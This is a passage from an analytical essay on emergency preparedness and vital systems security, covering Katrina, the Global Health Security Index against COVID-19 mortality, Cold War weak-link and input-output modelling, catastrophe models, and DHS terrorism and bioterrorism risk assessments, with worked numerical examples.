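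Lakoff gives Robert Kupperman, a security analyst, an important role in what followed. According to Cultural Anthropology's *The Generic Biothreat, or, How We Became Unprepared*, a teaching guide to the article, Kupperman identified problems common to crises and developed a method of preparing for them. Like all-hazards planning, his method made it possible to apply techniques developed for war or terrorism to epidemics. Exercises were one of those techniques. Lakoff argues that they made officials feel the urgency of an event that had not happened and revealed weaknesses in the response.

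In the 1990s, security officials became more interested in infectious disease, while microbiologists gave up hope of defeating it. *Pre-empting Emergence* (Cooper, 2006) quotes a 1992 report by Joshua Lederberg and colleagues, who thought it impossible to predict when and where a new disease would emerge but were confident that new ones would, a view very close to "not if, but when". In 2002 Congress set the same emergency procedures for biological attacks and emerging diseases, and in 2004 it approved $5.6 billion for vaccines and drugs against biological threats. Official documents said the two dangers should be treated as identical because there was no sure way to tell them apart.

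Lakoff calls the result a generic biological threat. A doctor who sees several patients with an unfamiliar fever needs a laboratory, isolation rooms and possibly a drug, whether or not someone released the pathogen on purpose. The argument is strongest for the first days of an outbreak. It is weaker for decisions about what to buy, because an attacker may choose a disease for which the government has no vaccine, whereas nobody chooses the disease in a natural outbreak.

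Cooper interprets these policies as pre-emption. In her view, such catastrophes come without warning and on a scale that overwhelms any preparation, so governments try to act on threats before they emerge. Each reading fits part of the programme, since buying vaccine for a known disease is preparedness, while trying to anticipate diseases that do not exist yet is closer to pre-emption.

### "We are not prepared"

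Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, a year after planners had written a scenario for a major hurricane. In July 2004, an exercise called Hurricane Pam had also let officials rehearse their response to a hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Yet the response to Katrina was so poor that it shocked a television correspondent who had covered disasters in Somalia and Sri Lanka. He saw bodies left in American streets. When an interviewer asked him what he had learned, he said that "we are not as ready as we can be".

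Lakoff noticed that successful simulations typically end with the lesson that officials need to prepare more. People draw this lesson from exercises that go badly, and also from real disasters that do. He therefore predicted that people would respond to Katrina by blaming poor implementation and coordination and asking for better evacuation plans and communications, rather than by questioning all-hazards planning. Congress largely confirmed his prediction in 2006, when it passed a law that strengthened FEMA and required a national programme of exercises. *Unprepared* (Lakoff, 2017) describes how health authorities had by then developed a system for examining failures of preparedness after the event to find new targets for improvement.

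If officials reach the same verdict almost every time, the verdict contains little information. Suppose exercises end with "we are not prepared" 99 times in 100 in places that really are unprepared, and 95 times in 100 in places that are well prepared. Someone who thought each equally likely before the exercise should afterwards put the chance of being unprepared at

99 / (99 + 95) ≈ 51 per cent

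The verdict has moved the estimate by one percentage point, although it may have a much larger effect on next year's budget.

Lakoff is also concerned that the question "are we prepared?" leaves out the poverty rate and the number of people without health insurance, even though such conditions helped to turn Katrina from a disaster into a catastrophe. Someone assessing readiness looks instead at evacuation plans, the electrical grid and how many extra patients the hospitals could take. Calhoun goes further, saying that talk of preparedness may distract people from deeper problems. In his view, officials had ignored data that clearly predicted the disaster and showed that the levees were inadequate, as part of a wider policy of cutting public services and leaving individuals to bear the risk.

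Defenders of exercises can reply that participants run them to produce a list of faults, not an overall verdict. Faults such as radios that can't communicate with one another can be fixed and checked again the next year. An exercise that reveals no faults was probably too easy. On this view, the problem with the Hurricane Pam exercise was the follow-up, because the planning it started was still unfinished when Katrina arrived. Defenders can also say that good planners do take poverty into account, because an evacuation plan has to include buses for people without cars.

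This is a good defence of exercises as a way to find faults. It also makes the objection easier to test, since places that have fixed more faults should do better in a disaster. New Orleans's rebuilt levees held against Hurricane Ida in 2021, which is encouraging but not quite the right evidence, because levees are a form of prevention. The city still lost power, which is the kind of failure that preparedness is meant to deal with.

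### Readiness scores and deaths from COVID-19

COVID-19 provided a much larger test. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index with academic and commercial partners. The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their international commitments, and their "risk environment", which includes political stability and social conditions. The United States ranked first and later reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

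One country is weak evidence, but early comparisons of many countries were also unfavourable to preparedness scores. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 with the index and with the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The correlations, 0.31 and 0.37, were weak and in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to have more recorded deaths.

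Two obvious explanations are that well-prepared countries tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19, and that they count their deaths better. The result also depended on when it was measured. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021 for the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom.

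Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries more carefully in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a *Lancet* study covering the period up to the end of September 2021. They used estimates of infections and deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) that correct for under-reporting. They analysed infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died, because a country might be good at stopping the virus but bad at treating patients, or the reverse. They adjusted infection rates for factors including season, altitude, income and population density, and death rates among the infected for factors including age and body weight.

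After these adjustments, neither the GHS Index nor the Joint External Evaluation had a meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Trust explained more of the variation in infection rates. The proportion of people who said that most people can be trusted accounted for 16.5 per cent of it, and trust in government for 7.4 per cent. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, there might have been 40 per cent fewer infections worldwide. This estimate assumes that trust caused the difference, but they also found that low trust is closely associated with income inequality and corruption, so the link with trust may partly reflect those.

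Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, published in *BMJ Global Health*, reached a more favourable result. They compared 183 countries by excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. To allow for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age:

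mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at American age-specific rates

A country with 5,000 excess deaths where 10,000 would be expected at American rates has a ratio of 0.5. The correlation between the index and excess mortality was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so once age was taken into account, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. After adjusting for income as well, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The average ratio, weighted by population, was 1.79.

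This result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths we use. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from IHME, and repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*:

| Source of excess deaths | Change in ratio for 5 more points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| WHO | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| *The Economist* | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

The link disappears with the WHO's or *The Economist*'s figures. In low-scoring countries, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's, and many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three organisations fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect, perhaps rightly, that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma,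 Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries had more complete data, which would hide some of the benefit of preparedness. But the favourable finding depends to an uncomfortable degree on estimates of unrecorded deaths.

Another reason for caution is that the income-adjusted result for the index as a whole narrowly missed statistical significance. Its p-value was 0.0015, and Ledesma and colleagues had set a strict threshold of 0.0009 because they ran 57 tests. Five of the eight researchers also worked at NTI or at Brown University's School of Public Health, which both help to produce the index, although they declared no competing interests. The data do not fully support the claim on the GHS Index website that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacities achieved lower death rates than less prepared ones.

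The parts of the index are more revealing than the total. The score for exercising response plans had no clear link with mortality, even with IHME's figures (−0.11, interval −0.29 to 0.06), and having emergency plans had a small one (−0.07). Of the six categories, the risk environment had the strongest link (−0.30), and the only one that held with the other estimates of deaths. Within that category, the links were particularly strong for effective government and "socioeconomic resilience". These are much closer to the living conditions that Lakoff said preparedness overlooks than to his four techniques.

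The United States fits this pattern. It had the highest score in the index, but only the 30th-best risk environment and the 41st-best mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that it had many capacities but used them badly, because states followed different strategies, official rules delayed testing and the public received mixed messages. If so, the index may have measured American resources correctly and still been a poor guide to what would happen. They describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans that was never meant to predict how countries would respond.

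The index may be a better guide to ordinary diseases. Before COVID-19, researchers writing for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre had found that the proportion of deaths from communicable diseases was 4.8 per cent lower for each additional 10 points on the index. Those diseases kill people every year, so a score can be checked against many events. COVID-19 affected nearly every country, but it was only one pandemic, and a virus that spread more slowly or mainly killed children might have produced a different ranking.

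## Vital systems security: protecting the systems a population depends on

Planners who prepare with stockpiles, plans and exercises also have to decide what to keep running. Collier and Lakoff's answer is the vital systems that a modern population can't do without for long. They began studying the subject after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Their working paper *Vital Systems Security* (2006) gave this kind of protection the name they have used since.

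Lakoff's essay for the SSRC describes two older kinds of security, one that defends the state's territory and one that looks after the population. They have existed side by side for about a century and sometimes conflict. Vital systems security emerged alongside them without replacing either.

| Form of security | Object protected | Kind of threat | Knowledge used | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
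| State security | The state's territory | Foreign enemies | Intelligence about what enemies can do and intend | Armed forces and weapons programmes |
| Population security | The health and welfare of the population | Regular events such as illness, accidents and poverty | Statistics on many past events | Pensions, sanitation, safety rules |
| Vital systems security | The interdependent systems on which collective life depends | Sudden disruption, possibly without precedent | Analysis of weak points, simulations | Backup equipment, stockpiles, response plans |

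An influenza outbreak can be a problem of all three kinds. A general may worry that a third of a regiment is sick, a health official about deaths per 100,000 people, and a power station manager about finding enough healthy engineers to run the plant. Institutions can also serve more than one purpose. A hospital's everyday diabetes care is part of population security, but planners who ask how many extra patients the hospital could take in a crisis are viewing it as a vital system.

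### From bombing targets to national survival

In *Succeeding through Failure*, Nucho interviews Lakoff about *The Government of Emergency* (2021), his and Collier's history of this way of thinking. Some of that thinking came from people who wanted to destroy vital systems. Between the world wars, American air power theorists tried to work out which "arteries" of an enemy's economy bombers should cut. After the Second World War, the Air Force wanted to know why Germany had kept producing weapons under massive bombing. It attributed this to German industry's spare capacity and ability to find substitutes for lost supplies. The Soviet threat soon gave planners a reason to ask the same questions about the American economy.

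Limn's *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival* describes how civil defence planning changed after the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bombs in the early 1950s. Planners had concentrated on evacuating cities and restoring local services, which made little sense if many of the cities would be destroyed. In 1956 a House of Representatives committee held long hearings on alternatives. William Stead, a consultant, told the committee that officials would have to "learn how to manage that damaged economy".

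The Office of Defense Mobilization, which planned the wartime economy, could already estimate which factories a given attack would destroy. But its head, Arthur Flemming, explained that it could not yet estimate the effect on production, because a finished product depended on a complicated chain of suppliers and subcontractors. An undamaged tank factory would produce nothing if the only plant that made some small part had burned down.

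### Strope's dry-dock

Walmer Strope, an analyst at the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory, gave the committee a simple way to think about such chains. He imagined a dry-dock for repairing ships that could withstand a blast of 50 pounds per square inch (psi). The dock got its electricity from a nearby power plant that could withstand only 5. Since the yard needs both, it can withstand only as much as the weaker one:

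strength of the yard = min(50, 5) = 5 psi

A blast of 20 psi would leave the dock intact but unusable, because it would disable the power plant the dock depends on. Since blast weakens with distance, a bomb could fall too far away to damage the dock and still put it out of action. Spending more on the dock would achieve nothing, whereas every improvement to the power plant would help until the plant could withstand 50 psi, as the dock already can.

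A second source of power would also help. Suppose the yard bought a generator that could survive 30 psi and run the dock alone. The yard needs the dock and either source of electricity, so its strength becomes

min(50, max(5, 30)) = 30 psi

As in the German lesson about substitutes, the generator makes the yard six times as strong without any changes to the dock or the power plant.

Strope's reasoning does not require a probability of nuclear war. If the yard is worth protecting at all, planners should protect the power supply before the dock, whether the yearly chance of an attack is 10 per cent or 1 in 10,000. This is probably the best example of what preparedness can offer when there is no base rate, since an engineer can work out what would fail first even though nobody can say how likely an attack is.

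How much to spend on protecting the yard still depends on how likely an attack is. The order of priorities also applies only to blast damage. In an epidemic, the weakest part of the yard might be the twelve people who know how to operate the dock.

### Pipelines and the whole economy

Strope thought planners could extend the method "ultimately to the whole nation". In 1960 the Stanford Research Institute finished a study for the federal civil defence office of how a nuclear attack would affect the petroleum industry. According to Limn, the researchers treated the country's pipelines as one network of pipes, pumps, tanks and controls. They assessed how vulnerable each component was, and how losing one or more components, or damage to related systems such as electricity, would affect the whole network.

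It is easy to see why a list of damaged components would not have been enough. Suppose a pipeline works only if all ten of its pumping stations do, and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. The chance that the pipeline still works is

0.9^10 ≈ 35 per cent

On average nine of the ten stations would survive, which sounds reassuring, but the oil would probably not arrive.

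Electricity makes the problem circular, because pumps need power and some power stations burn oil. Under contract to the same office, the National Planning Association built a computer program that could follow such connections through the entire economy. The program, called Program Analysis for Resource Management (PARM), covered thousands of economic activities. Government planners had already used matrix algebra in the 1940s and 1950s to describe the economy as a set of activities that consume one another's products.

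A toy economy with only two industries shows the principle. Suppose each unit of oil takes 0.2 units of electricity to produce, and each unit of electricity takes 0.5 units of oil:

electricity produced = 0.2 × oil produced + electricity for everyone else

oil produced = 0.5 × electricity produced + oil for everyone else

Before the attack, the economy produces 40 units of electricity and 100 of oil. The oil industry uses 20 units of the electricity and the power stations burn 20 units of the oil, so everyone else gets 20 units of electricity and 80 of oil. The attack destroys half the power stations, which cuts electricity production to 20 units, but it does not damage the oil industry. If officials reserve 10 units of electricity for hospitals and other users, the oil industry gets the other 10 and can produce only 50 units of oil. The power stations need 10 units of that oil, so everyone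 else gets 40, half as much as before.

Officials could divide the electricity differently, but each extra unit for the hospitals would leave everyone else with five fewer units of oil. At 18 units, there would be no oil left for anyone outside the power stations. Officials can use a model to see this trade-off, but they have to judge for themselves how much oil a hospital's electricity is worth.

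The toy model also assumes that every industry keeps using the same ingredients in the same proportions. German industry had survived the bombing partly by finding substitutes, so a model with fixed proportions would have exaggerated the damage. Omitting a connection between industries would have made the estimate too low. Nobody knows how accurate PARM was, because there was never a nuclear war to test it against.

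By 1962 Edward McDermott, director of the Office of Emergency Planning, could describe his agency's responsibilities as food, fuel, transport, telecommunications and constitutional government. Planners later applied the same thinking to natural disasters, electricity grids and pandemics. Its military origins do not make it wrong for those problems, but the original planners imagined a sudden blow followed by a recovery, and it is unclear how well their methods suit a danger that lasts for two years and damages no buildings.

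### Reflexive biopolitics

Foucault used "biopolitics" to mean government concerned with the life and health of a population. In *Vital Systems Security*, Collier and Lakoff (2015) call the protection of vital systems "reflexive biopolitics", meaning that governments now have to manage risks created by modernisation, including by their own earlier efforts to protect people. They take the idea partly from Beck, who used "reflexive" for dangers that come from the systems built to overcome hunger, poverty and disease.

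Before Victorian cities piped clean water to every house and carried the sewage away, bad water killed people every year, but a city could not lose its whole water supply at once. The new systems saved many lives, and death rates fell. A century later, the pumps run on electricity and residents no longer have wells, so a long power cut can leave a million people without safe water.

Building the system may still have been the right decision. Suppose it prevents 1,000 deaths a year, and a complete failure would kill 5,000 people. It would have to fail completely more than once every five years, on average, to cause more deaths than it prevents. The city can therefore decide to keep its pipes and buy generators for the pumps without knowing the exact failure rate.

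A protective system can also cause harm while it is working. Collier and Lakoff, in *The Problem of Securing Health*, the introduction to a collection on biosecurity, mention biomedical laboratories and industrial food production among the possible sources of new disease threats. Stronger backup systems help keep a water supply running, but they do not make a laboratory accident less likely, and may make one more likely by allowing the laboratory to operate through power cuts. The phrase "reflexive biopolitics" covers both dependence on a system and harm that the system itself produces, but weak-link analysis deals mainly with dependence.

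Collier and Lakoff ask whether vital systems security techniques might manage the dangers that Beck thought insurance could not. In his conversation with Nucho, Lakoff said it remains to be seen whether these techniques are enough.

### Emergency government without exceptional powers

A government that has to restore electricity or contain an epidemic may want to override the law. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, writing in the 1920s, and later the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben centered their accounts of the state on the "state of exception", in which a government suspends the legal order to deal with a crisis. Agamben argued that the state of exception had become a normal way of governing, and after September 2001 many scholars applied his idea to the "war on terror".

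Collier and Lakoff reply that vital systems security "does not require recourse to extraordinary executive powers". Its techniques let officials administer emergencies as a normal part of constitutional government. Installing a generator requires no such powers, and if legislators have already set out in law who may ration fuel and under what conditions, a president does not have to claim that power during a crisis.

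*'Security, Economy, Population'* (Collier, 2018) argues that American reformers in the 1930s invented much of the legal machinery for handling emergencies specifically to avoid a state of exception. When Franklin Roosevelt became president during the Great Depression, the federal executive had few experts and little authority to manage an economic collapse. He took exceptional powers, but the Supreme Court soon ruled against them. Reformers then looked for a legal way to act quickly. Congress passed statutes in ordinary times that gave agencies standby powers, usually with legislative oversight, and it put some of those powers beyond the president's direct control. The Banking Act of 1935, for example, concentrated authority over the Federal Reserve in a board of qualified people and protected the board from presidential interference.

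Collier was answering the political economist Jacqueline Best, who had argued that scholars were too ready to give up the idea of the exception. She pointed out that the expert bodies that handle economic emergencies are partly insulated from the democratic process. She also connected the response to the 2008 financial crisis with the later rise of the authoritarian right, and saw both as exceptional politics. Collier objected that these bodies act under statutes and that courts can review their actions, and he was more worried that politicians would destroy them.

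In *Governing Emergencies*, Adey, Anderson and Graham agree with Collier and Lakoff that the state of exception is only one way of governing emergencies, not a model for all of them. But they add that the other ways may not be separate from it, and that calling something an emergency can make disproportionate measures look justified.

The disagreement is easier to settle for preparations than for the response to an emergency. Stockpiles, exercises and vulnerability studies don't need exceptional powers. But in a pandemic governments close businesses and keep people at home, and then the wording of the standby law matters. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned many evictions across the United States under a 1944 public health law. The ban lasted, with interruptions, until August 2021, when the Supreme Court sided with landlords who had challenged it,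 finding that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its authority.

Collier could call this an ordinary dispute about a statute, in which the government lost and obeyed the ruling. Best could say that an agency had controlled millions of tenancies for most of a year under a law that few people had imagined using that way. Both descriptions seem accurate. Collier and Lakoff are right that emergency government can stay within the law, but a lawful power can still be too broad or too far from voters' control. They do not answer that part of Best's objection in their history.

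The reformers also assumed people would trust the experts. Lakoff told Nucho that they had not foreseen today's widespread distrust, which he considers a potential weakness of the whole model. The link between trust and lower infection rates during COVID-19 suggests the weakness is serious.

### Who comes first in a pandemic

Health officials often rank diseases by burden, the death and illness they cause in a population. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018), an essay on Lakoff's work, explains that preparedness planners also consider a disease's possible impact on vital systems, and perhaps give this more weight. The two rankings can differ a lot. A disease that kills 50,000 people a year steadily has ten times the burden of one that kills 5,000 in a fortnight, but only the second might fill every hospital bed in the country.

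Lakoff finds this concern with systems in the early response to COVID-19. One aim of closing schools and businesses was to "flatten the curve" by spreading cases over a longer period so that they did not overwhelm the health system. Suppose 12,000 people in a region will each need an intensive-care bed for a week, and the region has 1,000 beds. If they fall ill evenly over four weeks, 3,000 need a bed each week and 8,000 in total go without. If they fall ill evenly over twelve weeks, everyone gets a bed, even though just as many people fall ill. In practice, a slower epidemic also gave researchers time to develop vaccines, so the policy could reduce the number of cases as well.

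Governments also had to decide which workers to treat as essential. Lakoff explains that the category covered people in sectors classified as critical infrastructure, which the government wanted to keep running. A supermarket cashier could therefore be essential while a university professor was not, which reverses the usual order of pay and status. The classification protected the food supply but not the cashier, who was expected to keep coming to work, where she was more likely to catch the virus.

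Vaccination makes the choice more explicit. The first doses should go to the people most likely to die if the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible directly, but to nurses, many of whom are young and healthy, if the aim is to keep hospitals running. When COVID-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, American officials followed both principles by putting health workers and nursing home residents first.

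An earlier American programme relied much more heavily on protecting the system. In 2002 the government planned to vaccinate up to ten million emergency and health workers against smallpox, partly because White House officials feared an Iraqi attack. Collier and Lakoff describe how the committee that advised the CDC could not produce a credible recommendation, because it had no probability of an attack to weigh against side effects that could be fatal. Many hospital workers doubted that an attack was likely and did not want to join a national security effort, and the programme faltered. Unlike strengthening a power plant, as Strope recommended, vaccinating health workers requires their consent, and they may want to see the calculation that preparedness was supposed to make unnecessary.

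### What happens to the population's welfare

Lakoff's SSRC essay also explains why questions about readiness leave out poverty and health insurance. Preparedness is designed for short, urgent events in particular places, so it may save victims in a crisis without addressing the conditions they lived in before it. Lakoff later told Nucho that Americans agree more widely on keeping vital systems running than on providing welfare. If so, an official who wants money for public health has good reason to ask for it on security grounds.

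Sledge (2025), in *The Securitization of American Public Health*, argues that this happened after 2001. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters brought new money and shifted local priorities towards bioterrorism and emergency preparedness. Sledge thinks that chronic disease and the social causes of ill health often went unaddressed, and that health departments lacked the basic capacity they needed for a crisis as long as COVID-19. Collier and Lakoff report that federal spending on civilian biodefence research rose about 26-fold, from $294.8 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005.

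The increase alone does not show that biodefence displaced anything. Without the fear of an attack, Congress might have spent the money on something unrelated to health, or not spent it at all. Sledge's argument is more convincing about staff and attention, since a small health department that has to write a bioterrorism plan has less time for diabetes.

Defenders of vital systems security can reply that stronger systems serve the population too. The House committee of 1956 made this argument when it said that protecting a shipyard's workers and protecting the residents of the surrounding city were "part of the same problem". Poor people need electricity and clean water as much as anyone, and are less able to buy a generator when the power fails. Advocates of biodefence make a similar argument, which they call dual use, that a better public health system will be useful in a natural outbreak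 even if no attack ever comes.

Collier and Lakoff point out that dual use is difficult in practice because health officials and security experts often disagree about which problems deserve attention. Security officials wanted a national system to detect outbreaks from data such as sales of over-the-counter medicines, but local health officials had different priorities for its design. They worked mostly on known diseases that occur regularly, and they cared about the quality of the data and how well it predicted disease.

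Planning for disruption is also separate from keeping a system in good repair. A city can have an excellent plan for responding to a burst water main but maintain its mains so poorly that they burst every winter. Lakoff made this distinction when Nucho asked him about the C– grade that American civil engineers had recently given the country's infrastructure.

Some welfare measures would pass Strope's test. A cashier without sick pay may go to work with a fever, and a patient without insurance may wait a week before seeing a doctor, by which time the outbreak is larger and harder to stop. A planner looking for weak links could recommend sick pay and insurance for the same reason they would recommend a generator. This partly answers Lakoff, but it gives the planner a reason to address poverty only when it threatens a system. Diabetes kills people every week without overwhelming hospitals, so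 a planner who looks only for sudden disruption may never put it on the list.

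## Enactment: knowledge from modelled and acted-out disasters

To protect a city's weak points, planners have to know what a disaster would break. For house fires, they can look up what earlier fires did. No such records exist for a nuclear attack on Chicago, so planners start with a list of what is in the city, suppose that a bomb explodes there, and work out what would happen to each item, either with a computer model or by acting it out in an exercise. Collier (2008), in *Enacting catastrophe*, calls this "enactment" and argues that it is a new form of knowledge about collective life, fundamentally different from the familiar social kind.

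To make his life table, Farr counted children who had already died and calculated a rate. A planner who enacts an attack instead counts the living people and standing buildings that a future attack could hit, so the inventory can be excellent even if such an attack has never happened.

Collier traces enactment through American civil defence in the late 1940s, the modelling of natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, and recent attempts to use terrorism risk assessment to allocate federal money. He argues that the experts' methods formed a coherent kind of knowledge and practice, and were not merely subjective or idiosyncratic. He seems right, though a coherent method can still give wrong answers.

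### Circles on a map

Civil defence planners in the late 1940s had two nuclear attacks to learn from, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two attacks in one war gave them almost no basis for estimating how often such attacks would happen. But surveyors had recorded the damage at different distances from each explosion, so planners could draw circles on a map of an American city and count what lay inside them. If half the people at a certain distance had died in Hiroshima, and 40,000 people lived in the ring at that distance on the map, planners would estimate 20,000 deaths there.

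Enactment still used statistics, since the number of residents came from an ordinary census. It also relied on the assumptions that an American city would burn and collapse as a Japanese one had, and that the bomb would be of similar size. Hydrogen bombs soon made the assumption about size obsolete.

By the mid-1950s the Office of Defense Mobilization had put its inventory on computer tape. According to Limn, the tapes held the location, shipments and workforce of about 20,000 factories in target areas, the 400 largest power stations, and the population at 25,000 locations. Staff chose a set of targets, ran a hypothetical attack on them, and computed the physical damage, radioactive contamination and casualties. They could then change the targets and run it again without estimating how likely either attack was.

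Governments that knew what damage a nuclear attack would cause still had to decide how to respond. *From Preparedness to Risk* compares Britain and Switzerland, which faced much the same threat. Britain relied on deterrence, while Switzerland briefly considered building its own bomb but instead built a vast network of shelters for its population.

### A storm in four steps

Hurricanes have a long record, but past claims could mislead insurers about future losses because the buildings in a storm's path change. A storm that crossed an almost empty stretch of Florida in 1930 produced few claims, but the same storm today might cross a city. Modellers could solve this by simulating the old storms over current buildings.

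A catastrophe model estimates the loss from a disaster in four steps. The modeller specifies an event, such as a storm with a certain track and wind speed. An inventory lists the property in its path, with its value and construction. A vulnerability curve gives the share of a building's value that each wind speed would destroy. The model then multiplies each building's value by that share and adds up the results to get the total loss.

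Suppose a small town has property worth $200 million, and three kinds of storm can hit it. This table gives the chance of each kind separately, and we assume the owners rebuild after every storm.

| Storm | Chance in a year | Share destroyed | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 in 10 | 2% | $4 million | $0.40 million |
| Severe | 1 in 50 | 15% | $30 million | $0.60 million |
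| Extreme | 1 in 250 | 60% | $120 million | $0.48 million |

The expected loss is the sum of the last column:

0.40 + 0.60 + 0.48 = $1.48 million a year

An insurer would charge this amount plus expenses, and something extra for the risk of having to pay $120 million in a single year. Even for hurricanes, the price depends heavily on the storms that insurers know least about. The extreme storm contributes about a third of the expected loss, although a century of weather records would probably not contain one. If its true chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $2.2 million, almost 50% higher.

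Now suppose nobody knows how often the storms come. To see what is left of the model, it helps to divide the town's property into houses, a hospital and an electricity substation:

| Property | Value | Moderate storm destroys | Severe storm destroys | Extreme storm destroys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | $100 million | 2% | 14% | 68% |
| Hospital | $80 million | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Substation | $20 million | 10% | 60% | 100% |

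A planner can still learn a lot from this. The substation is the weakest of the three, and in a severe storm the hospital would be nearly intact but might have no electricity. Weak-link analysis is meant to find this kind of connection, and the planner might therefore buy the hospital a generator. But the table doesn't give a price for the risk. It would be the same if every storm were a hundred times rarer, even though the expected loss would fall from $1.48 million to $14,800 a year.

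With the frequencies restored, we can also calculate what it is worth to protect the substation:

(0.1 × 2) + (0.02 × 12) + (0.004 × 20) = $0.52 million a year

The substation makes up a tenth of the town's property by value but 35 per cent of the expected loss. Complete protection would be worth up to $520,000 a year, before counting the harm from a power cut. Without the frequencies, the planner knows that the substation will fail first but can't tell whether protecting it is worth $5,000 a year or $5 million.

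Preparedness and risk assessment can therefore use the same events, inventory, vulnerability curves and losses, and differ only in whether they use the column of frequencies. The contrast between them is less sharp than comparing a life table with an evacuation exercise suggests. An insurer and an emergency manager could simulate the same storm on the same computer and use different parts of the output.

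City governments now do something similar. Collier and Cox (2021), in *Governing urban resilience*, studied New Orleans, New York and Greater Miami, where officials mostly lacked the capacity to model the effects of climate change themselves. They find that insurers' models help these officials locate risks and compare the costs and benefits of reducing them. They argue that insurance can also give governments the means to act, in reply to scholars who had argued that it shifts the burden of climate risk from governments to individuals.

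The models can estimate the cost of damage to a flooded house, but they can't determine whether the owner or the taxpayer should pay for it. *Neoliberalism and Natural Disaster* (Collier, 2014) describes how American officials in the 1960s hoped that insurance would both reduce flood losses and compensate victims fully. They also had to decide how much of the responsibility belonged to people who had built on flood plains and how much to the government.

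### Scoring threat, vulnerability and consequence

After September 2001 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to divide grants among cities that all wanted protection from terrorism. Analysts proposed scoring each city by a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

When risk is fully quantified, threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack in a given year, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Analysts can estimate vulnerability and consequence by enactment, much as they would for a storm. Threat corresponds to the storm's frequency, but there have been too few large attacks to estimate it by counting, so analysts have to use their judgement.

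Suppose analysts give one city a threat of 2 per cent, a vulnerability of 50 per cent and a consequence of $10 billion, for a risk of $100 million a year. They give a second city a threat of 1 per cent, the same vulnerability and a consequence of $4 billion, for a risk of $20 million a year. If a grant is divided between the cities in proportion to risk, the first gets 83 per cent. Had the analysts put the first city's threat at 0.5 per cent, it would get 56 per cent. They could hardly tell from the record of past attacks which figure was better, so a large part of the grant depends on a judgement that the losing city has good reason to dispute.

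Sometimes the dispute is about the inventory. In 2006 DHS cut New York's main urban security grant by about 40 per cent, from roughly $207 million to $124 million, and listed no national monuments or icons for the city on its worksheet. Officials explained that they had listed famous buildings under other headings and had counted the Empire State Building, for example, as a large office building. New Yorkers could check the inventory by observation, unlike an estimate of the probability of an attack.

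### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

DHS also tried to assess the risk of biological attacks. A 2004 presidential directive required it to do so every two years to guide biodefence spending. The first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, ranked 28 pathogens by risk. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, to review the method.

Five members of the review committee summarised its findings in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). DHS built the assessment around an event tree, a diagram of branching steps from the decision to attack to the consequences. Dozens of specialists estimated probabilities for the branches, and the consequences came from computer models, including epidemic models that divide a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infected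 or removed. In the terms of the storm example, DHS enacted the losses and filled in the frequency column by asking experts.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the department's results, and that its models were far more detailed than the data could justify. Parnell and colleagues explain that the epidemic models needed values that nobody had measured for any pathogen on the list, so analysts made broad assumptions and the output looked more precise than it was. Small differences in such assumptions can greatly change the results. If nobody intervenes and each patient infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, compared with 59,049 if each patient infects three.

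The committee's most important objection was that DHS had treated terrorists like earthquakes. Experts had given fixed probabilities for choices that an intelligent attacker would make after looking at the defences. Parnell and colleagues argue that the same method would have produced an insignificant risk for the attacks of September 2001, because experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and weapon, and the number of deaths would have been multiplied by these.

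That argument is only partly convincing. Each path through an event tree may be very unlikely, but an analyst adds up all the paths, and the total need not be small. Fixed probabilities are a more serious problem when a government uses the model to choose its defences. Suppose an attack would kill 900 people at one place, 800 at another and 100 at a third, and experts think each is equally likely to be the target. The expected number of deaths, if an attack takes place, is

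(900 + 800 + 100) / 3 = 600

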